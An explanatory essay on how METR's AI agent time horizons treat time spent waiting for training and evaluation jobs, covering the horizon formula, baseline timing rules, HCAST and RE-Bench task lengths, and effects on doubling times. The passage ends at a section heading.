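# How AI agent time horizons count time spent waiting on compute

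## What a time horizon measures, and the different clocks in a research task

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program called the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. Agents can write code, start a training job and act on the result. METR, a research nonprofit, tests them on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and reports the result as a length of time called the agent's time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

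Those two hours are human hours. They are fairly easy to count for most programming tasks, because someone sits down, works and finishes. Machine learning research is harder to time, because a researcher may spend an hour setting up an experiment, start a training job, and then have little to do until the evening. If the task took eight hours from start to finish and the researcher worked for two of them, testers could reasonably record the human time as either two hours or eight, and the time horizon depends on which they chose.

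### Why METR rates agents by human time

A typical AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a percentage score. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that over the years, models climb from near the bottom of a benchmark to the top, after which its scores no longer distinguish them. Comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 therefore requires intuitively comparing results from two different benchmarks.

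*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) places 170 tasks on a single scale according to how long they take a person, from about one second to about 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours. The paper places both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, on this scale. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she discloses that she works at METR.

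Human time also predicted how often agents succeeded at a task. Kwa and colleagues regressed the average success rate on each task against the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.83, meaning that task length accounted for most of the variation.

It is less clear what a task's length is meant to represent. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation do it in about the time others need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, although the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can already solve olympiad mathematics but still fail at errands, and he thinks length comes closer to capturing the ability they lack, which he linked to something like the number of actions a task requires. He called that idea "problematic and mushy" and did not want to overstate it. If it is even roughly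 right, training jobs are an odd case, because a six-hour run adds six hours to a task but hardly any actions.

### The formula

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks against the clock, and uses the successful attempts (the baselines) to set each task's human task length, *t*. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

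P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The fit gives two numbers for each agent, *h* and β. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, because when a task's length *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal to (*h*/*t*)^β. The 80% horizon is the task length at which those odds are four to one, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio between them is nearly four, so β was close to 1. When β is 1, the odds are *h*/*t*, and an agent succeeds two times in three on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and one time in five on tasks four times as long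 as that horizon.

These are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon for any success rate *q* as the human time at which an agent's success curve passes through *q*, so the curve need not be logistic. They refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A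 METR (2026) note on modelling assumptions estimates that, for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The published figures are therefore uncertain regardless of what the human hours include.

METR (2026) updated its task suite and put the long-run doubling time of time horizons at 196 days. In March 2026, Cotra reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

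### A horizon is not a running time

The time horizon formula has no term for how long the agent takes, and Nguyen and Fithian state outright that the method ignores it. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours, though people often read it that way. METR caps the time and the amount of text an agent may use on a run, but within those limits a success after ten minutes counts the same in the fit as a success after five hours.

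According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up. Many also write code faster. METR does not publish exact times, which vary a lot with the setup and the company serving the model.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, tried to correct the misreading in a METR note of January 2026. He wrote that the time horizon of AI agents is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate." Serial labor excludes work that splits into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex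 system, where each fix exposes the next fault.

Only half of that description fits a training run. The run is serial, because nobody can analyse the finished model before it exists, but it is not labour, because nobody is working. Kwa's phrase is a good answer to the misreading he had in mind, but it does not settle whether the hours of a training run should count towards the length of a task.

### Five clocks

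In a hypothetical task, a researcher writes code for one hour, starts a training run that lasts six hours, and then spends one hour analysing the result. She does no other work on the task during the run. An agent would do the coding and analysis four times as fast, but the training run would take just as long.

| Clock | What it includes | The invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Human wall-clock time | Everything from start to finish of a person's session, waiting included | 8 hours |
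| Active human time | Only the time in which the person is working on the task | 2 hours |
| Agent wall-clock time | Everything from start to finish of the agent's attempt, waiting included | 6.5 hours |
| Job running time | The time the training or evaluation job spends executing | 6 hours |
| Calendar time | Dates and hours as they pass in a real workplace, with queues, nights and weekends | 25 hours, if the job queues until late evening |

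The 25 hours run from nine on Monday morning, when the researcher starts, to ten on Tuesday morning, when she finishes. She submits the job at ten on Monday, but the shared machines are busy until ten that night, so the job finishes at four in the morning. She comes back at nine and works for another hour. If the machine had been free and she had stayed beside it, she would have finished at five on Monday afternoon.

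In METR's own evaluations, the roughly 1,000 agent runs behind one horizon estimate should take about a day. But the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and staff have to check suspicious successes by hand.

Job running time is also different from compute waiting, which is the time when a running or queued job holds up the work. If the researcher could write half of her analysis code during the run, the job would still take six hours, but she would wait for only five and a half of them. The task would take seven and a half hours of wall-clock time, and her active time would still be two hours. The amount of waiting in a task therefore depends partly on how much other work the person or agent gets done while jobs are running or queued.

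In the table, the agent is four times as fast as the researcher on the active part of the task, taking 30 minutes against her two hours. From start to finish it takes 6.5 hours against her eight, which makes it only about 1.2 times as fast, so calling it "several times faster" can be misleading. Both totals include six hours of waiting for the training run. Working faster would not shorten that wait, but the agent could shorten it by choosing a shorter run or making the training code more efficient.

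### What depends on the choice of clock

The first thing to find out about any such metric is which clock it uses, and the label doesn't always make this clear. METR does not use the same clock everywhere. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of how much AI helps researchers, participants had eight hours of *active* human time to make a training script run faster. A reader could easily mistake this for the same quantity as the "eight hours" beside a time-horizon task.

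The choice changes the estimated horizon, *h*. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and a β of 1. The curve predicts that the agent will succeed one time in three if the invented task is recorded as an eight-hour task, and two times in three if it is recorded as a two-hour task. The label doesn't affect what the agent can do, so the estimate of *h* has to change instead. If METR relabelled its training-heavy tasks from eight hours to two, the same successes and failures would produce a shorter horizon.

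The growth trend is less sensitive to changes in task times than the horizons are. If every task time shrank by the same factor, every agent's horizon would shrink by that factor too, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined other errors in the human times, such as failed attempts and guessed lengths. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

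That is only partly reassuring, because waiting does not affect all tasks equally. A three-second question about file names involves none, while a task that requires training a model may involve a lot. Kwa argues that METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length should not matter much to the doubling time. The arithmetic supports him for the long-run trend, since a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were three-quarters waiting and the shortest had none, switching to active time would remove two of those doublings and lengthen the doubling time by about 18%. But going from a one-hour horizon to a 12-hour one takes fewer than four doublings, and losing two of them would more than double the doubling time. This is a deliberately bad case, and nothing here shows that METR's long tasks contain that much waiting, but it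 suggests that the choice of clock could matter mainly for recent growth. Kwa passes on a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

It is unclear whether a time horizon carries over to real research, where experiments can run for days or weeks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them. Real projects also draw on context that a newcomer lacks, which is why METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Working hours and elapsed hours are also easy to confuse. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, by which they meant 167 working hours. A training job that runs day and night for a week takes 168 hours. If every hour of the run counts, a researcher who launches that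 job on a Monday morning and reads the result the following Monday has completed a one-month task.

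## How human task length is measured, and whether waiting counts

Whether that week-long job adds 168 hours to a task depends on how METR runs its timer and how it handles tasks that nobody has finished while being timed. METR has published a clear rule for how the testers who check new tasks should count waiting time. It is less clear what rule applies to the contractors whose times set most task lengths.

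### Who METR hires and what it asks of them

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a 2025 suite that covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. To time the tasks, METR contracts professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. David Rein, HCAST's lead author, told AXRP that times from people picked at random would mean little, because they don't do this kind of work.

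*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the original time horizon paper, describes how METR times people on tasks. The person making a timed attempt, whom METR calls a baseliner, works in the same computer environment as the agents and tries to reach a target score. METR records the screen and sound and reviews the recordings for cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

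Measured task length depends heavily on who does the task. In a small test on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. But a training run takes equally long for both. The invented task from the previous section has two hours of work around a six-hour run. Someone ten times as fast would cut the active time to 12 minutes, but the whole session would only fall from eight hours to 6.2. If waiting counts, the length of such a task depends less on whom METR hires.

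METR times its shortest tasks differently. These are the software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps such as picking a file. METR's own staff do them in a purpose-built web app, where the timer starts after the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task. METR has therefore already excluded some elapsed time where it would have distorted the result.

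HCAST's human task times include time spent reading instructions. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Similar recordings could show how long baseliners waited for compute jobs, but the review's findings don't include a figure for this.

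### What happens to the timer while a job runs

Kwa and colleagues don't state in their account of the baselines whether the timer stops during a training run. They say they recorded the duration of people's attempts, and the plainest reading is that waiting counts, because an attempt continues while a job runs. But this is an inference from their wording, and METR didn't count waiting in a closely related procedure.

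Before using a task from an outside author, METR usually wanted someone else to try it, to find bugs and loopholes. *Quality Assurance*, part of METR's guide for task authors, tells these testers to keep a timer and log their progress about every half hour. They should pause the timer for breaks, while filling in the paperwork, and when a long-running program, such as one training a machine learning model, blocks their progress. They can spread the task over several days.

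A tester following this rule would record the invented task as two hours. If she wrote half of her analysis code during the run, she would still record two hours, because she would not be blocked for that half hour and the timer would keep running. The rule therefore comes close to measuring active human time. It probably still counts short waits, since METR sets no threshold for "long-running". Someone who runs 30 two-minute evaluations is unlikely to stop the timer for each one, so that hour of waiting would be included in the task's length.

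The paid baseliners may not have followed the same rule. METR encouraged its testers to use AI and work at a normal pace, but it restricted AI tools for HCAST baseliners and paid them to hurry. Kwa and colleagues also exclude the testers' runs from the baseline data because they "did not follow strict baseline conditions".

Whether the timer runs during waiting would also affect how people work. If it runs and there is a bonus for speed, a baseliner has reason to choose the shortest training run that reaches the target score. If it pauses, a longer run adds nothing to her recorded time, so she might train overnight rather than spend an hour making the code more efficient. Subtracting the waiting from a session in which the timer ran would therefore not show how long she would have worked if it had paused.

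### Successful attempts and the geometric mean

METR used only the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 in the paper's HCAST data. Rein argues for dropping the rest because a success shows objectively that someone can do the task in a given time, while a failure can have causes unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR may have misjudged the person's expertise, or the infrastructure may have broken. The pay scheme also made failures less informative, because contractors could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a hard task for an easier one.

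Failed attempts still give some information about task length. If someone gives up after five hours, the task might have taken them longer. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use such incomplete observations, but Rein thinks METR would need more attempts per task to do this well. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, and Kwa and colleagues expect they may have underestimated the lengths of these tasks.

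Attempts also mostly ended at eight hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes two hypothetical tasks, one that takes one to ten hours and another that takes one to 100 hours. If both get successful baselines, their measured lengths will be about the same, because only attempts shorter than eight hours count.

If the timer runs during jobs, this limit is a particular problem for training tasks. The invented task takes exactly eight hours when everything goes right, so a baseliner who finds a bug after the first six-hour run has no time for a second. METR would then either record eight hours, based only on people whose first run worked, or have no successful baseline and need to estimate the task's length.

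When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. For two baselines of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. People's times tend to differ by ratios, and METR uses the geometric mean so that a few very slow attempts don't dominate. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts agents' success better. In his METR note, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

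Because the published length is a geometric mean, readers cannot remove the waiting from it without knowing the individual times. If these two people, who worked for two and eight hours, also had to wait for a six-hour run, their sessions would last eight and 14 hours, with a geometric mean of 10.6 hours. Subtracting the run leaves 4.6 hours, but the geometric mean of their active times is four. METR would have to subtract the waiting from each attempt before averaging.

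### Tasks that nobody has timed successfully

In the original suite, 148 tasks had human baselines and 21 relied on researchers' estimates. A METR author who replied to the HCAST contributor put the cost of baselining at over $150,000 and said they wished METR had baselines for every task.

For a task without a successful baseline, METR may use an expert's estimate, the lengths of similar tasks, or the time from a quality assurance run. The quality assurance times exclude long training jobs if testers followed their instructions. If the contractors' timers kept running during such jobs, METR's scale counts whole sessions for some tasks and mostly active time for others.

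It is less clear whether an expert's estimate includes waiting. METR's *Specification*, the part of the guide on planning a task, suggests that task authors might write down "time and cost estimates for a human to do the task", but it doesn't mention jobs. METR also allowed an "expedited" check for tasks too long to test in full. The tester read the instructions, explored the environment, described an approach and sometimes got hints or partial solutions, then estimated how long the full task would take. This part of the guide doesn't mention waiting either. Someone who had just read the rule about pausing the timer would probably leave out training time, while someone thinking about when the finished work could be handed in might include it.

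The question also arises outside machine learning. One of the hard tasks Rein described is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. He thought METR had only an estimate of the human time for this task. A solver has to understand and adapt the known attacks, and may then have to wait while a search program runs. Whoever estimates the task's length has to decide whether to count that wait.

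METR's payments gave task authors a reason to count waiting time. According to METR's *Introduction* to the guide, it offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete a task, until it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. At that rate, the invented task would earn $600 if only the work counted and $2,400 if the training run counted too. There is no evidence that authors exploited this, and METR could adjust their figures.

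No baseliner completed one HCAST contributor's task, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester, but not METR's final estimates of 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version. If the easy version takes no longer than the hard one, METR's ratio between them is wrong by a factor of at least 1.8.

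### What Time Horizon 1.1 and its successor contain

Estimates became more important when METR enlarged the suite for Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 others, including 26 that received a new human time.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with a human baseline | 6 | 5 |
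| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31, but the number with human baselines fell from six to five. The other 26 use estimated times. The five may not be ordinary baselines either. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, so an HCAST task could hardly have a measured length above that. The original suite also included seven research engineering tasks from RE-Bench, which count as eight hours long because participants had a fixed eight hours for each. Most of the long tasks with baselines are therefore probably from RE-Bench, and METR may have almost no measured completion times above eight hours.

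METR's release note doesn't give the number of tasks that involve training a model, but at least four of the 170 tasks in the original suite do. These four, all from the seven-task RE-Bench, are speeding up a fine-tuning script, predicting the best settings for a large run from small ones, building a language model from a restricted set of operations, and turning GPT-2 into a chatbot. A fifth RE-Bench task, repairing a model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), allows fine-tuning but may not need it. None of the 66 SWAA tasks can involve training, because each takes under a minute. The 97 HCAST tasks could raise the total, since they include machine learning problems that Kwa and colleagues don't sort by whether they train anything.

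Kinniment and colleagues introduced newer tasks, known as TH2, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes them as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix. Paying several people to finish a task gets harder as the task gets longer, so how estimates treat waiting is likely to matter more for TH2 than for the original suite.

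### What counting waiting does to the numbers

If waiting takes up the same share of every task, counting it lengthens every time horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. For example, if three-quarters of the wall-clock time is waiting, every horizon is four times as long in wall-clock time as in active time.

Longer tasks might also contain proportionally more waiting. A simple way to model this is to let wall-clock length *w* grow as a power of active time *a*:

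*w* = *c* × *a*^*k*

Here *c* is a constant, and *k* is above 1 if the share of waiting rises with task length. Taking logarithms gives log *w* = log *c* + *k* log *a*. When this is substituted into METR's curve, the agent's predicted chance of success on each task stays the same if the wall-clock horizon is *c* times the active-time horizon to the power *k* and the slope β is divided by *k*. Each doubling of the active-time horizon then multiplies the wall-clock horizon by 2^*k*, which is *k* doublings, so the wall-clock horizon's doubling time is the active-time horizon's doubling time divided by *k*. At *k* = 1.25, a doubling time of five months becomes four months.

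The table shows a hypothetical series of agents whose horizon in active time doubles every five months. The last two columns use *c* = 1, with both times in hours, so a one-hour task involves no waiting.

| Month | Active-time horizon | Wall-clock horizon if waiting is always three-quarters | Wall-clock horizon at *k* = 1.25 | Share of waiting at *k* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour | 0% |
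| 5 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 hours | 16% |
| 10 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 5.7 hours | 29% |
| 15 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 13.5 hours | 41% |
| 20 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 32 hours | 50% |

Every column uses the same agents, but over 20 months the active-time horizon doubles four times and the wall-clock horizon at *k* = 1.25 doubles five times.

Even a constant waiting share affects forecasts, because many of them estimate when horizons will reach a fixed number of hours, such as the 167 working hours that METR uses for a month. In the table's scenario, the active-time horizon reaches 167 hours after about 37 months. The wall-clock horizon gets there after 27 months if waiting is always three-quarters of the total, and after 29.5 months at *k* = 1.25. The constant share therefore brings the date forward by ten months without changing the doubling time. But those 167 wall-clock hours would include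 only about 42 hours of work, so the forecast would be about a much smaller project.

The power law also can't hold for tasks of every length. With these numbers, it would make a 15-minute task shorter in wall-clock time than in active time, which is impossible. A more realistic version would have no waiting in tasks under an hour and a growing share of waiting in longer ones, so the change would mainly affect recent doublings.

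It is unknown whether the real *k* is closer to 1 or 1.25. A long programming task may involve no more waiting than a short one, while a long research task may involve several training runs. For comparison, the change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about as much as a *k* of 1.26 would. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and its explanation doesn't involve waiting. Still, reasonable decisions about the tasks can change the doubling time by this much.

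### Consistency and the lengths of long tasks

Kwa says that METR made reasonable judgement calls about baseline conventions and that "the most important thing was to be consistent". He was writing about how skilled baseliners should be, how to treat failures and which average to use, and he accepts that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He didn't discuss waiting, but his argument applies to it too. If METR treats waiting the same way for every task, it can still rank agents and compare their progress on one scale.

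Arithmetic supports his point that consistency matters. Suppose that over ten months an agent's horizon moves from tasks with three hours of work and one of waiting to tasks with eight hours of each. The doubling time is 7.1 months in active time (three hours to eight) and five months in wall-clock time (four hours to 16). If METR counted waiting only in the shorter tasks, because contractors left their timers running while testers on the longer tasks paused theirs, the horizon would appear to go from four hours to eight, and the doubling time would be ten months. If it counted waiting only in the longer tasks, the horizon would appear to go from three hours to 16, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months. Both of these fall outside the range between the two consistent measurements.

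METR's public documents don't make clear whether its task lengths meet this standard. Even if they do, consistency only makes the results comparable with each other. Two timing methods, each applied consistently, can give doubling times of five months and four months.

Some of METR's own staff have raised the more general problem that the estimated lengths of long tasks may be wrong. Tom Cunningham worries about such errors, and Cotra doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times. Waiting could cause such errors. If estimators include the time jobs take to run and baseliners' times exclude it, long tasks will look too long and recent growth in time horizons too fast.

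The HCAST contributor tested part of this concern by redoing the 2025 analysis without the estimated tasks. The result hardly changed, and the trend still pointed to agents completing month-long tasks before 2030. One of the contributor's explanations was that agents at the time never succeeded at most of the estimated tasks, so errors in their lengths barely affected the fitted curves. The check is reassuring about the original paper, but such errors matter more as agents start to solve those tasks. The contributor warned that using HCAST to test much stronger models without a new round of baselining could make progress look artificially steep. Time Horizon 1.1 partly did this by adding long tasks with estimated times to measure stronger models.

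A METR researcher who replied to the contributor ranked the organisation's claims by confidence. METR was most confident that there was some kind of exponential trend on its tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, less again in the horizons of particular agents, and least confident that any of this generalises to real software work. That order fits the effects of waiting. In both worked cases, waiting changes the horizons but growth stays exponential, and the doubling time changes only in the case where the share of waiting rises.

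The published results offer only a weak check on how much waiting the long tasks contain. If waiting suddenly became common above some length, human times would jump there without the tasks becoming much harder for agents, and the line relating difficulty to human time would flatten. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line outside the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. This is slight evidence against a sudden jump in waiting among the long tasks, although there are few of them. It can't rule out a gradual increase, because the power law would also produce a straight line, with a gentler slope. A better test would be to label the tasks that require training and check whether agents succeed on them more often than their recorded lengths predict.

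## What a fixed time budget measures in RE-Bench

Each participant in RE-Bench gets eight hours to improve a piece of machine learning code as much as possible, and a program scores the result. The clock keeps running while models train, so waiting clearly counts in these seven tasks. METR also uses the eight-hour budget as the length of each task when it calculates time horizons. It is less clear how a budget can be a task's length when participants aren't trying to finish.

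### Seven tasks and a clock that doesn't stop

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *RE-Bench*. Five of its seven tasks involve or allow training or fine-tuning a model. Another is to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor (GPU). The last is to build a scaffold that gets an older language model to solve competition problems in the programming language Rust. Most of the tasks come with one or more Nvidia H100s, GPUs that companies use to train AI models.

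Participants begin with a starting solution and a scoring function, a program that returns a number such as the running time of a script or the error of a trained model. In most tasks they can run it whenever they like. To average over tasks with different units, Wijk and colleagues rescale each raw score *s*:

normalised score = (*s* − *s*_start) / (*s*_ref − *s*_start)

Here *s*_start is the score of the starting solution and *s*_ref is the score of a strong solution that a person wrote in advance. An attempt that makes no improvement scores 0, one that matches the reference scores 1, and there is no upper limit. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About a quarter of the attempts reached 1, and nearly a fifth ended at 0.

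A normalised score depends on the scale of the raw one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, gives an example from the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script. The script first took 300 seconds, the reference solution took 94, and the AI model got it down to 47. The model's normalised score is 1.23 if time is measured in seconds, and 1.60 on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts as equal progress.

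The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let RE-Bench's human participants use language models but restricted this for its HCAST baselines. RE-Bench attempts last eight hours regardless, so this help can't shorten them, but it can raise the human scores that agents are compared with.

A training run takes the same amount of time from the budget whether a person or an agent starts it. On the invented task from the first section, the person needs all eight hours. The agent finishes after six and a half, but the remaining 90 minutes are too short for another six-hour run, so both complete one experiment within the budget.

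### One budget, many attempts

Testers can divide a budget of 32 hours into shorter attempts, each starting from scratch, and keep the best result. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, describes RE-Bench tests that allowed 16 attempts of two hours at each task. To estimate the best score that 16 attempts would typically produce, Google ran 24, drew many random samples of 16 from them and took the highest score in each sample. In the 2024 study, some agents had attempts of only 30 minutes.

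The length of an attempt determines which experiments are possible. The table uses an assumed 20 minutes per attempt for the agent to read the task, write code and score the result.

| Length of each attempt | Attempts in 32 hours | Longest training run that fits | Total time on reading, coding and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 64 | 10 minutes | 21 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 hours | 16 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
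| 8 hours | 4 | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 32 hours | 1 | 31 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

A two-hour training run fits only into the eight-hour and 32-hour attempts, however large the total budget is. The agent also can't use the result of one attempt to plan the next, which is most of what a researcher does with a slow experiment. This hardly matters for the fine-tuning script, which takes five minutes before any improvement, so an agent could run it more than 20 times in two hours. Splitting the budget into separate attempts therefore suits tasks with short jobs, and a benchmark that relies on it can't contain many tasks with long jobs.

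Keeping the best of several attempts helps most when results vary a lot from run to run. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice the gain is usually smaller. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of single attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions when any of eight attempts could count. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, the figure for eight attempts would have been 77%. It evidently won medals in the same competitions repeatedly and had almost no chance in many of the others.

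METR similarly explains why running a successful agent twice doesn't double the improvement. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it will spend most of a second run looking for ones it found in the first.

Using the best of several attempts also requires knowing which one was best. In most RE-Bench tasks the agent can see its own scores, so picking the highest is fair. The task of predicting settings for a large training run hides the scores, and for that task Google uses the average of the attempts. Chan and colleagues' figure for eight attempts is more generous, because it counts a medal in any of them even though the agent could not tell which attempt had won it.

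For the agents of 2024, splitting the time into several attempts seems to have worked at least as well as one long attempt. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours for each and in 11.8% with 100 hours. With six separate 24-hour attempts, it earned medals in 17.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the six attempts, because they add up to 144 hours and a medal in any one of them counts, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o needed long uninterrupted stretches of time.

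### The 2024 results and later scores

Wijk and colleagues found that the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR has since described the pattern as agents doing better than humans on small time budgets and worse on large ones, and it sees the same pattern in PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate research papers.

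But the human score at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people. Suppose three-quarters of experts score 0.2 and the rest score 1. A single attempt then averages 0.4, while the best of four averages about 0.75, although nobody has worked longer than eight hours. The human lead at 32 hours therefore partly reflects how much experts differ. It is weak evidence of what one person could do with four days, or with an experiment that runs overnight.

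The two-hour result may understate what people can do with a hard limit of two hours. The experts knew they had eight hours, so they could sensibly spend the first part of that time reading the code.

Agents have improved a lot since then. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both did better on average than the reference solutions. Models released since probably score higher. Google's averages aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because they leave out two tasks that need internet access. A model that scores above 1 also hasn't necessarily beaten the best of four experts, since the reference is a fixed solution and not the top human result. Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for automating AI research.

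### How eight hours became a task length

HCAST tasks have a target score, and METR measures how long people take to reach it. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed time of eight hours and no target score, so METR used eight hours as the task length and had to choose a pass mark. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of the people who had spent between seven and nine hours on the task. An agent's run succeeds if it scores at least that high.

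The two procedures can give different lengths for the same work. Suppose five people end their eight hours with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 0.6, and three of them pass, having first reached that score after eight, five and three hours. Under the RE-Bench rule, the task's length is eight hours. If METR had set 0.6 as a target from the start and kept only the successes, as it does for HCAST, the length would be the geometric mean of those three times, or 4.9 hours. The HCAST method can't give a longer length than the RE-Bench rule, because nobody can pass after the session ends, and it gives a shorter one whenever someone passes early.

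Pass-or-fail scoring also discards most of what RE-Bench measures. A run that ends just under the human average counts the same as one that achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues note that the models they tested usually got a zero for partial progress, because the models were still below human level on these tasks. Steady improvement in the underlying scores can therefore look like no progress for several generations of models, followed by rapid progress once scores reach the pass mark.

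The time horizon is also based on single runs, not the best of many. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task and used the share of runs that passed. An agent that passes one run in eight has a success rate of 12.5%, but the best of eight runs would pass about two times in three. Assuming that Google DeepMind split the budget as it had for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27 therefore doesn't show what its time horizon on these tasks would be.

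### What length means when a task has no end

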